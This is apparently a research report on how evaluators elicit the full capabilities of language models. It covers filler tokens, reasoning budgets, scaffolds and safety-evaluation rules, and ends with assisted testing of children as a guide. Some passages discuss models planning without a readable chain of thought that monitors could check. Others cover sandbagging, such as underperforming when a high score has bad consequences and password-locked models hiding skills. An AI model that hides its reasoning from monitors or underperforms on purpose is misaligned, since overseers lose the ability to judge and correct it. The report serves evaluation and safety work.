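| The problem, repeated several times | 51% |
| A budget of 12,000 tokens for written reasoning | 91% |

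Models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler unless researchers had trained them to use it. Opus 4.5's gain of about 6 points is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference to the gain.

Filler gives the model more positions in the text at which to calculate, and the answer can draw on all of them. But the evaluator fixes the filler in advance, so no result from the last layer goes back to the first. The model can do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of them. That would explain why filler recovered only about 6 of the 46 points that written reasoning gained. The problems involved a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt's results don't show whether filler helps with other kinds of problems.

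Filler contains no information about the answer, so the model can't learn anything from it. An evaluator measuring the most a model can do without written reasoning should therefore allow filler or repeat the question, which worked as well as filler for Opus 4.5 and better for weaker models.

Greenblatt also had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for AIME. With the question repeated five times, the model solved about half of the problems it had rated at three to four minutes.

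A year later the figures were much higher. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models it had tested reached about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. These times estimate how difficult the problems are, not how long the model took. They also aren't directly comparable with Greenblatt's, which came from different problems rated in a different way. Even so, many problems that recently required written reasoning no longer do.

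Better pretraining is part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models are better at reasoning without a chain of thought when their base models have lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks developers to publish both figures for their models. One plausible reason is that people often write down a conclusion without their reasoning, so a model has to do some of that reasoning within a single pass to predict the conclusion.

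Wang and colleagues also found that some changes of architecture help. A looped transformer, for example, runs the text through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so the length of a pass can vary. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared Ouro models with four loops and with eight. On most tasks, both versions wrote about the same amount, so you can't tell from the length of the text how much calculation went into each token.

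draganover cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If that's right, Astra's 40 minutes and the earlier models' 6 may come from quite different amounts of calculation per token. "No written reasoning" would then be the same rule for every model but not the same budget, and a measure such as opaque serial depth would be a better basis for comparing them.

### How much reasoning to permit

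An evaluator who allows reasoning has to decide how much, because a long chain of thought can contain many attempts. Suppose each approach a model tries takes 1,000 tokens and has an independent 5% chance of working, and the model can recognize a right answer. It would solve 5% of problems with 1,000 tokens, which is enough for one approach, and about 92% with 50,000 tokens, which is enough for 50.

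Long reasoning resembles pass@k, except that the model has to notice its own mistakes and commit to one answer. Success after long reasoning is therefore better evidence of ability than one success among 50 separate answers. But a model that can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones gains little from an extra 49,000 tokens of reasoning.

The token limit also affects how to interpret a failure. If an evaluator cuts the model off at 8,000 tokens, some of its wrong answers will be unfinished. The dispute over Apple's 2025 study of reasoning models on puzzles was partly about whether unfinished answers show inability.

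Fixing exactly how much a commercial model reasons can be difficult. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that companies offer, describes an effort setting in Anthropic's models that adjusts how deeply they reason. The setting is coarse, and the model still determines for each request whether and how long it reasons. Two evaluators who choose the same setting may therefore get quite different amounts of reasoning on the same question.

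An evaluator may also be unable to see the reasoning. Some of Anthropic's newest models leave it out of their replies by default, and OpenAI's reasoning models return only a summary and a count of the reasoning tokens. A model may therefore have reasoned before giving a short reply that shows no working. To test ability without reasoning, the evaluator has to turn reasoning off and confirm that the reasoning token count is zero, or force an immediate answer as Greenblatt did.

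Evaluations are more useful when they report accuracy at several token budgets. OpenAI plotted accuracy against the combined length of the reasoning and answer for its open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, at low, medium and high reasoning settings, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Readers can then find the accuracy at the length that suits their own use. A single score at the highest setting doesn't show whether the model needed 2,000 tokens or 16,000, and two models with equal scores at that setting may score very differently when limited to 2,000.

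Forbidding all written reasoning makes sense when testing what a model could do without leaving a readable trace. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers commonly use one AI system to check another by reading its actions and its reasoning. A model that needs written reasoning to do a task gives the monitor something to read, but one that can plan the task without it may not. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind that post, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

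For that purpose, the dangerous ability is what the model can do without written reasoning, and evaluators should try as hard to raise that score as any other best-case score. They should allow solved examples, repeated questions and filler text in the prompt, and perhaps a little fine-tuning on immediate answers. An ordinary test with reasoning switched off would probably understate the risk.

A low score without written reasoning is weak evidence that a model is holding back, even if the model scores well with it. The Codex definition of misalignment requires that the model could have produced the better answer. If a model needs 900 written steps to square a number 900 times, it could not have produced the answer at once, so an evaluator who forbids those steps causes the failure.

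The case is less clear when the model chooses how long to reason. If it stops after 200 tokens and fails a problem that it solves with 5,000, it could have succeeded, but it may have misjudged the difficulty. An evaluator who tests for unwillingness by varying the consequences of a high score should therefore compare the length of the reasoning as well as the answers. A model that reasons briefly only when a high score would have bad consequences for it is underperforming, even if every step it writes is correct.

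## Tools, the software around a model, and the rules of safety evaluations

A model that writes out its reasoning still does all the computation itself, but a model that uses a calculator does only part of it. The hypothetical model from the start of the report scored 100% on three-digit multiplication with a calculator, which shows what the model and calculator can do together but not what the weights can do alone.

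How much the calculator contributes depends on the test. On a list of multiplications it performs the tested skill, but on a word problem about trains it only does the arithmetic, and the model still has to work out that it should divide the distance by the speed. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by testing the tool without the model. A short program that picks out the numbers in each question and multiplies them on the calculator would get every plain multiplication right, so a perfect score on those questions isn't evidence of the model's ability. The same program would fail most word problems, so a model that does much better on them must be contributing something.

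The evaluator can also make the tool return wrong answers. If the calculator gives 1,442 for 412 × 35, a model that can estimate the product will detect the error, because the answer should be above 12,000. A model that copies down 1,442 is relying on the calculator for the whole task.

A search engine can supply facts, including the published answers to a public test. Whether to allow one depends on the purpose of the test, as it does with a textbook in the prompt. A code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, is harder to classify because the model supplies the method and the interpreter carries it out. A dispute in 2025 was partly about whether solving a puzzle means supplying the method or carrying it out.

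### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers asked for the full list of moves and checked each move with a simulator. They analyzed 25 attempts per model at each size, and let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 write up to 64,000 tokens.

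Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but models began to fail at around eight, and accuracy fell to zero on larger puzzles. Accuracy also collapsed on the other puzzles, at different sizes. Near the collapse, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked generalizable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

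Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the test. Part of the reply was about output limits. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, which gives the token counts below. The last column, added here, gives the probability that a model would write a flawless list if it had an independent 99.9% chance of getting each move right.

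| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the list | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens makes the puzzle impossible with 13 or more disks, but it can't explain failures at eight or ten. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models chose to stop early. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". If so, the models could have done more than they did, and an evaluator could test for this by telling them to continue. But *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no answer was cut off at a limit of 30,000 tokens, and concludes that token limits were not the main problem. Letting the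 model make one move at a time and see the resulting position didn't delay the collapse in performance either.

Small errors that add up are a more likely cause of much of it. The last column shows that a model with no special difficulty at any size can go from mostly right to almost always wrong within a few disks. This isn't the whole explanation, because Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

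The other objection was that some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, yet the test counted failures on those puzzles against the model. Shojaee and colleagues later limited this puzzle to fewer than six pairs. The objection doesn't apply to their result at small sizes, since Claude also failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

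*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested only solvable versions and found that models could solve some with more than 100 pairs, despite failing at three. A boat that holds four makes the puzzle easy at any size, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back for the next, and so on. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the same study found that models still struggled at about eight disks.

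Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it. More importantly, the interpreter carries out the steps, while the Apple researchers were testing whether a model can follow a procedure exactly for hundreds of steps.

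The two sides' evidence is more compatible than their titles suggest. Models that wrote the program knew the method, and models that were given the method in the prompt did no better, so the models' problem was accuracy over a long list of moves. They could do the task if it was to solve the puzzle by any means, but not if it was to write out every move without a mistake, which a patient person with a pencil could do for 255 moves. Failure at writing out the moves isn't enough to support the paper's conclusion about reasoning in general.

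By 2026 models were writing such programs for games they had never seen. ARC Prize, a foundation that makes reasoning tests, let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run its own code while it played. In a maze game with guards and patrols, the model first wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. The interpreter ran the programs, but nobody had given the model the rules the programs encoded.

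### The same model in two scaffolds

That game comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small two-dimensional games that come with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed, so a win that takes more actions earns less. A model needs a scaffold to play, and ARC Prize's standard scaffold is deliberately minimal, with no tools.

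In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games that the public can't see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to how the scaffold handled memory. After each action, the scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning, leaving it with only its recent moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages.

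OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarizes old messages instead of dropping them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Neither change altered the weights or gave the model any information about a game, so both were elicitation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standardized setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

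When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results for the hidden games. The "provider adapter" keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
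| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter was cheaper at every setting, costing $17,332 to $23,457 against $26,098 to $49,791 for the standard scaffold, so the higher scores did not come from a bigger budget. The reasoning setting had almost no effect on the adapter's score, whereas the standard scaffold's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The bottom row is odd because the score rose by more than 60 points with reasoning turned off, when there should be little private reasoning to keep. Compaction presumably caused most of that gain.

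ARC Prize uses the two scores to measure different things. The standard scaffold shows how models compare when each has the same plain interface and must decide for itself what to write in its notes. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. The adapter shows how well a model plays with the memory features its developer built for it. A low score on the standard scaffold may therefore reflect poor note-taking as much as poor play. Poor note-taking is a real weakness, but someone who reads the score as a measure of how well the model learns new games will underestimate the model.

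ARC Prize describes the runs in which Astra wrote its own programs as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people it tested had neither an interpreter nor a scratch pad. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), excludes scaffolds designed specifically for these games from the official ranking and puts them on a separate, unverified one. This limit is sensible because someone who knows the games can write their own understanding into such a scaffold. But the paper predicts that the best general improvements will end up behind the developer's interface. Its example is written reasoning, which outside researchers first added to GPT-3 and which later became part of OpenAI's o1. A technique that counts as part of the scaffold may therefore later count as part of the model.

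*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. On the standard scaffold, Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, at 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable at 97.72%, apparently with an adapter, so which of the two models scores higher depends on the scaffold. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained the most of the three, going from 49.8% to 97.5%.

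Comparing scores from different scaffolds also distorts measures of progress over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for presenting the 99.9% as the sign of a new era. The gap between that score and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% reflects both a better model and a better scaffold. When both models use the standard scaffold, the increase is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

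### What safety evaluators must allow

ARC Prize can publish both scores and let readers choose between them. Safety evaluators usually have to reach one verdict, and if their permitted set is too narrow, they may clear a dangerous model for release. A verdict can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published GPT-5.6 Sol's tripled score on public games 20 days after the date that ARC Prize gives for the model.

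Several bodies have written rules or guidance for this problem. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarizes the practice of the British government's testers. Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind often revise their own frameworks, so the dates in this table matter.

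| Rules | Interventions | Budget | Margin for later improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Better prompts, tools, choosing among several answers, scaffolds, several copies of the model working together | None in the published summary | None in the published summary |
| EU code (2025) | State-of-the-art elicitation, at least matching what likely misusers could do and the tools of expected use | Adequate staff, computing and time | Required, but with no number |
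| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | Further training and other improvements after pretraining | Under 1% of the cost of training the model | Six times the effective compute |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | The highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, the best available scaffolds | Not fixed | No fixed multiple |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2024) | Tests designed to give early warning | Not fixed | A buffer, with retests planned after each sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress |

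"Effective compute" means the amount of training computation, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a new method gets the same result with half the computation, using it with the original amount doubles the effective compute.

Under all of these rules, a refusal doesn't count as inability. OpenAI's framework requires testing a version of the model that rarely refuses. The 2024 revision of Anthropic's policy assumes that attackers might bypass the safeguards or steal the weights, so its evaluators also test models without harmlessness training. Otherwise the rules mostly list interventions without setting limits on them. An evaluator who tries three prompts and one who spends a month on scaffolds could both believe they had followed the rules. Anthropic's 1% limit was unusual because someone could check it, but for a model that cost $100 million to train, it allows almost $1 million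 of further training, which is easily enough to teach the model something new.

The AI Security Institute's summary is more specific about method. Its researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data from leaking into the setup, and report failed attempts as well as successful ones. They also consider who might misuse the model. People differ in how well they write prompts and judge answers, and in how much computing they can afford. It would therefore be natural to use several permitted sets. A test for an amateur with a chatbot would allow ordinary prompts and a search engine, while a test for a well-funded team that has obtained the weights would also allow fine-tuning.

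Guidelines from METR, the testing organization that measures time horizons, divide the failures that remain after reasonable elicitation into real and spurious ones. A failure is spurious if a fairly easy change to the prompt, scaffold or training would probably remove it. Crashed tools and refusals are typical examples. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* warns that evaluators may overestimate a model if they mistake real failures for spurious ones.

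Suppose a model passes four of ten tasks, fails four because a tool crashed, and fails two through its own mistakes. Counting the crashes as failures gives 40%, and counting them as successes gives 80%. Leaving them out gives 67%, but that assumes the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. Long tasks give a tool more chances to crash, so the tasks left out may well be the harder ones. The evaluator can avoid this assumption by fixing the tool and running the four tasks again.

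### How large a margin to leave

An evaluator needs an estimate of how much a model usually gains after its training ends, because rerunning the tests can't account for improvements that nobody has invented yet. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed expressing such gains in a common unit, the increase in training computation that would have produced the same improvement. If a benchmark score rises by 5 points each time the training computation doubles, and a new scaffold adds 15 points, the scaffold is equivalent to three doublings, or eight times the training computation.

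"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) estimates how much extra training computation would match the gains from published improvements in prompting, tools, scaffolds, answer selection and training data. Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. The AI Security Institute gives the same range, five to twenty times, as its reason for taking elicitation seriously.

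Measuring scaffold gains in effective compute lets evaluators check whether a safety margin is large enough. Anthropic's first policy planned a test after every fourfold rise in effective compute and left a sixfold buffer, so the remaining margin could be as small as a factor of 1.5 just before the next test. A new scaffold worth a factor of five would exceed that, unless the evaluators had already used one as good. Careful elicitation can therefore partly replace a large margin, because evaluators who have tried the best known scaffolds need to leave room only for future ones.

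But a gain in this unit applies only to the task where it was measured. A calculator may help enormously with long multiplication and not at all with translation, so a typical value from public benchmarks could badly understate the gain on one dangerous task. The unit also can't express a gain when scaling alone would not reach the same score. For example, a model with a 64,000-token limit can't write out the moves for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, however much it is trained, so the gain from an interpreter has no equivalent in training computation.

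Safety evaluations of models with released weights need to permit the widest set of methods, because anyone can fine-tune such a model and the developer can't take it back. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They didn't limit themselves to drawing out abilities the model already had, since someone misusing it would have no reason to. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. The trained model may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

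## Assisted testing of human learners as a guide to testing models

The rules for safety evaluations list the kinds of help an evaluator may give a model, but they rarely explain how to measure it. Psychologists who test children have worked on this problem since the 1930s. In an ordinary intelligence test, examiners may not help, because help makes children's scores hard to compare. Some psychologists thought a child's response to help was worth measuring, so they had to find ways to help without simply teaching the answers.

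### Two children with the same score

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who died in 1934, argued for assisted testing in a lecture published in English as *The Dynamics of the Schoolchild's Mental Development* (2011). He described two ten-year-olds who could each solve the problems that a typical eight-year-old solves, so an ordinary test would rate them as equal. With the examiner's help, one solved problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other got only as far as problems for nine-year-olds.

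Vygotsky's zone of proximal development is the distance between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help from an adult or a more able child. It is four years for the first child and one year for the second. He compared the skills a child has mastered to fruit, and those in the zone to buds. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (translated 2017), he argues that children will soon do alone what they can now do with help. He therefore expected the assisted score to predict development better than the unassisted one, which measures only development that has already happened.

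As evidence, he sorted schoolchildren by IQ and by the size of their zones. He reported that children with similar zones made more similar progress at school than children with similar IQs. But the lecture gives no sample sizes or correlations, so we can't tell how much better the zone predicted progress. He also measured progress relative to each child's starting point. In his example, a child who goes from 5 words a minute to 15 has tripled her reading speed, while one who goes from 20 to 30 has improved by half. Both gained ten words a minute, so which of them learned more depends on the measure.

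An examiner could show the child a full solution and ask the child to repeat it, start a solution and let the child finish, or ask leading questions. Vygotsky didn't specify how much of each kind of help to give or when to stop. A full solution contains far more information than a leading question, so two examiners could easily find different zones for the same child.

Vygotsky believed that people can imitate only what is already nearly within their reach. Someone who is stuck on an arithmetic problem can finish it after seeing the first steps on a blackboard, but someone who knows no higher mathematics gains nothing from watching a solution. If that is right, we learn something about the child whenever help works.

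### Open help, counted hints and repeated tests

Psychologists who followed him developed tests with help built in. *Dynamic assessment* (Elliott, Resing and Beckmann, 2018) distinguishes dynamic testing, which uses help to measure ability more accurately, from dynamic assessment, which uses the measurement to decide how to teach a particular child. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do is mostly interested in dynamic testing.

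Reuven Feuerstein, an Israeli psychologist who assessed young immigrants with low scores on ordinary tests, did not fix the help in advance. In his Learning Potential Assessment Device, the examiner teaches during the test and adapts to each response, for example by slowing down an impulsive child or asking for an explanation. This may be the best way to find out how much a child can achieve. But each child gets different help, so a difference between two children's scores may come from the examiner.

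Joseph Campione, Ann Brown and Roberta Ferrara instead gave every child the same hints in the same order, from vague to explicit. The Feuerstein Institute's *LPAD* (2023) counts Campione and Brown's method among the more systematic of the later approaches. Suppose the problem is to continue the series 2, 6, 12, 20. An invented set of hints might be:

| Hint | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Look at how you get from each number to the next |
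| 2 | Write down the differences |
| 3 | The differences are 4, 6 and 8, so work out what comes next |
| 4 | The next difference is 10, so add it to 20 |
| 5 | The answer is 30 |

The examiner gives one hint at a time until the child solves the problem, and the score is the number of hints the child needed. After the child has had some practice, the examiner gives transfer problems, which use what the child has learned in a new form. A child who has only memorized the answer "30" will fail on 3, 8, 15, 24, where the answer is 35. A child who has learned that the differences go up by two will solve that problem but not 1, 2, 5, 14, 41, where the differences triple and the answer is 122. To solve that one, the child must have learned to look for a pattern in the differences.

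Counting hints makes scores comparable, but it treats all hints as equal. Here the first hint is little more than encouragement, while the fourth leaves the child only an addition to do. The hints also assume that the child is working with differences, so a child who sees the series as 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4 and 4 × 5 may find them confusing.

Other psychologists gave a test, then a standard lesson, then a second test, and used the gain as the score. Gains are often unreliable, because each test has some random error and subtracting one score from the other combines the errors. If both tests have reliability r and equally spread scores, and their scores have correlation c, then

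reliability of the gain = (r − c) / (1 − c)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.9 and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the gains between them have a reliability of only 0.5, so half the variation in gains is noise. A lower correlation would make the gains more reliable, but it would also make it less clear that the two tests measure the same skill.

Raw gains are also hard to compare between children who start at different levels. In 1991 Susan Embretson proposed a model that treats the change as a separate ability. In its simplest form, with one lesson between two tests, it is

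P(correct before the lesson) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P(correct after the lesson) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + δ − b)))

where θ is the child's initial ability, b is the difficulty of the question and δ is the change. On questions of equal difficulty, a child who goes from 50% to 73% and one who goes from 90% to 96% both have a δ of about 1. The model therefore doesn't penalize strong children for having little room to improve. It can't remove the random error, though, and whether the two children really learned the same amount depends on whether the curve suits the skill.

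### What assisted scores predict

Ferrara's dissertation, *Learning Mathematics in the Zone of Proximal Development* (1987), studied why some young children respond better than others to their first mathematics lessons. Campione and Brown later reported that tests of the children's knowledge and general ability explained about 22% of the variation in how much they gained. The number of hints the children needed explained about another 34%, nearly all of it from hints on the transfer problems rather than on the original problems.

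A 2008 study by Lynn Fuchs and colleagues followed 122 third-graders through 16 weeks of lessons on word problems. Before the lessons, the researchers tested the children's language and mathematics, and how well they learned some algebra with help. On problems similar to those in the lessons, the type of lesson was enough to explain the results. On less similar problems, the assisted algebra test, language and earlier mathematics all helped predict who would do well.

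In a 2008 review of 24 studies, Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs found that ordinary and assisted tests predicted later achievement about equally well overall. Assisted tests seemed to do better when the help didn't depend on the child's answers, which is some support for using fixed hints.

Grigorenko and Sternberg (1998), in *Dynamic Testing*, reviewed the main approaches to testing people while helping them, and concluded that the idea had great potential but had not yet fulfilled it. The motivation is sound because, as Hahm explains in a summary of the review also titled *Dynamic Testing*, ordinary tests measure skills that people have already acquired, and whether they acquired them depends partly on their schooling and upbringing. But a test with help must also be reliable and standardized, and this gets harder the more freely the examiner helps.

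Twenty years later, Elliott and colleagues found that support for dynamic assessment still came mainly from case studies. Feuerstein had hoped that assessment would identify weak thinking processes that teachers could then repair, but few of the 50 studies in a review of such teaching showed that it worked. Elliott and colleagues also argue that the accuracy of a prediction depends on what happens after the test. Their hypothetical student, Olivia, has low scores but does well with help. If her school never gives her that help, her potential will probably stay hidden and a prediction based on her assisted performance will fail.

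Dynamic tests also take a lot of time. *Dynamic Testing of Instructional Needs* (2025) describes this as a common explanation for why so few people use them, and tries a version with only the training stage.

### A zone for each question

Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, apply Vygotsky's idea to models. The help is solved examples in the prompt. They sort questions into those a model answers correctly with no examples, those it answers correctly only with examples, and those it gets wrong either way. The second group is the model's zone of proximal development.

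One study tested eight Llama models on grade-school math problems and on a task that asks whether a text is for, against or neutral toward something. For each question, it collected possible examples, some similar to the question or its answer and some not, and chose those that most increased the model's probability of giving the correct answer. With these examples, an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well in math as 70-billion-parameter models. A standard method that picks examples by similarity, without using the answer, scored about 20 points lower on average.

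Cui and Sachan call their result a lower bound on what a model can learn from examples, because a better search might find better examples. But the result could also overstate the model's skill. The search uses the correct answer to choose separate examples for each question, and that choice can convey the answer. The for-or-against task has only three possible answers, so the search might succeed just by choosing examples with the right label. As a control, the evaluator could run the same search for a randomly chosen label and see how often the model gives it. The result for math is more convincing, because a math answer is harder to convey through other problems.

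Cui and Sachan also try to predict which questions fall in the zone. Their formula is close to Embretson's:

P(correct) = σ(θ·α − d + g × θᶜ·αᶜ)

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, d is the question's difficulty, and θ·α measures how well the model's skills match the question. The last term is the gain from examples, and g is 1 when the prompt contains examples and 0 when it doesn't. The formula doesn't account for which examples the model received. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its predictions of success with examples scored 0.82 in math but only 0.66 on the for-or-against task. Cui and Sachan suggest that results on some tasks depend more on the choice of examples, which we would also expect if the examples were conveying the label.

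The zones differed between models. For an average pair of models, the one that solved fewer math problems without examples shared 84% of its solved problems with the other. For problems solved only with examples, the same measure of overlap was 58%. Examples chosen by similarity also turned correct answers into wrong ones on up to 14% of the math problems and 18% of the for-or-against questions.

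Cui and Sachan's closest test of Vygotsky's prediction is a fine-tuning experiment. The problems a model could solve alone were the easiest for it to learn, followed by those it could solve only with examples (its zone of proximal development), then those it couldn't solve even with examples. Results were usually better when training started with the problems that examples were predicted to help most than when the order was random. But harder problems would be harder to learn anyway, and Cui and Sachan didn't compare their order with one based on unassisted scores. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the assisted score predicts learning better than the unassisted one.

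### Supplying the earlier steps

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, a Google DeepMind paper, uses a more controlled form of help. It tests models on each step of a task with no help, with correct earlier answers, and with wrong earlier answers. People wrote more than 33,000 questions for it, covering 46 steps in ten tasks.

These are the average results for 12 models, on steps that depend on earlier ones:

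| Kind of step | No help | Correct earlier steps | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | about 51% |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 41% | 72% | 54% |

The models look worst at reasoning when they work without help, but when given the correct earlier steps, they do better at reasoning than at spatial or temporal steps. This means that many of their reasoning errors begin with something they misread. The four best models also score nearly the same with this help.

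Supplying a single well-chosen step gave 84% of the improvement from supplying every step. In one task, supplying one step raised the final score from 27% to 65%. The most useful step was rarely the one the model did worst. In tasks where the final answer depended on more steps, supplying the most useful step gave 76% of the full improvement, while supplying the one the model did worst gave only 36%. An evaluator writing hints therefore can't rely on a model's scores on individual steps to find the most helpful hint.

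Wrong earlier answers made all 12 models worse at perception and spatial steps, as expected, but ten of the models did better at reasoning with wrong earlier answers than with none. The researchers chose the wrong answers at random, so these can't have taught the models the right ones. They may have helped by showing what the earlier steps were, as a solution outline does. In long tasks that required choosing one action after another, wrong answers eventually helped about as much as correct ones.

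The comparison between correct and wrong answers isn't quite fair, because the researchers often drew correct spatial answers on the image but gave wrong ones only as text, so some of the benefit could come from the drawings. The score with correct earlier steps, which the paper calls "intrinsic capability", also depends on how someone divides the task into steps. If the task is to add up the dice in a photograph and the evaluator supplies the number on each die, the score measures only the model's ability to add.

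### Where the comparison breaks down

Vygotsky expected assisted scores to predict a child's future performance because the child keeps developing, but a model with fixed weights does not develop. Unless the software around it stores notes, it keeps nothing from the help it received in a session and will need the same hints next time. Its assisted score predicts how it will do when users give it similar help, so, as with Olivia, the prediction depends on what happens after the test. Predicting what the model will later do alone makes sense only if its developer trains it further, and then the training may matter more than the zone. Cui and Sachan note that their method measures a model's current zone and is less suited to following how the zone develops.

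A model's lack of memory between trials makes testing much easier. A child remembers the first hint, so a second test partly measures practice. An evaluator can give each hint to a fresh copy of the model, in any order, and repeat the same question hundreds of times. This removes practice effects and most of the random error in the gains. The evaluator can also easily find the point at which help starts to work. Two models might both solve 40% of a set of problems alone and 80% with three hints, but one might reach 80% after the first hint and the other only after the third.

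Vygotsky's assumption about imitation doesn't hold for models. A model can copy a proof that it could not have produced, or follow a worked solution line by line with new numbers. A model's success after a demonstration is therefore weaker evidence than he took a human learner's success to be, and it becomes more important to test transfer. The evaluator can write hints for one set of problems and then test the model on problems that need the same idea in a different form. Few-shot prompts need the same check, since their examples may show the model a procedure that works only on similar problems.

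Counting hints also assumes that the learner is trying. Elliott and colleagues mention children who shrink from a test after an initial failure, and a sympathetic examiner can often help them. But a model that is hiding a skill doesn't need the information in the hints. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models might fail after every hint except the one that gives the answer, so the count would make them seem far from having the skill. Yet a single training example often restored much of it. If a model gains nothing from detailed hints but improves sharply on new problems after very little training, the evaluator has reason to suspect that it already had the skill.
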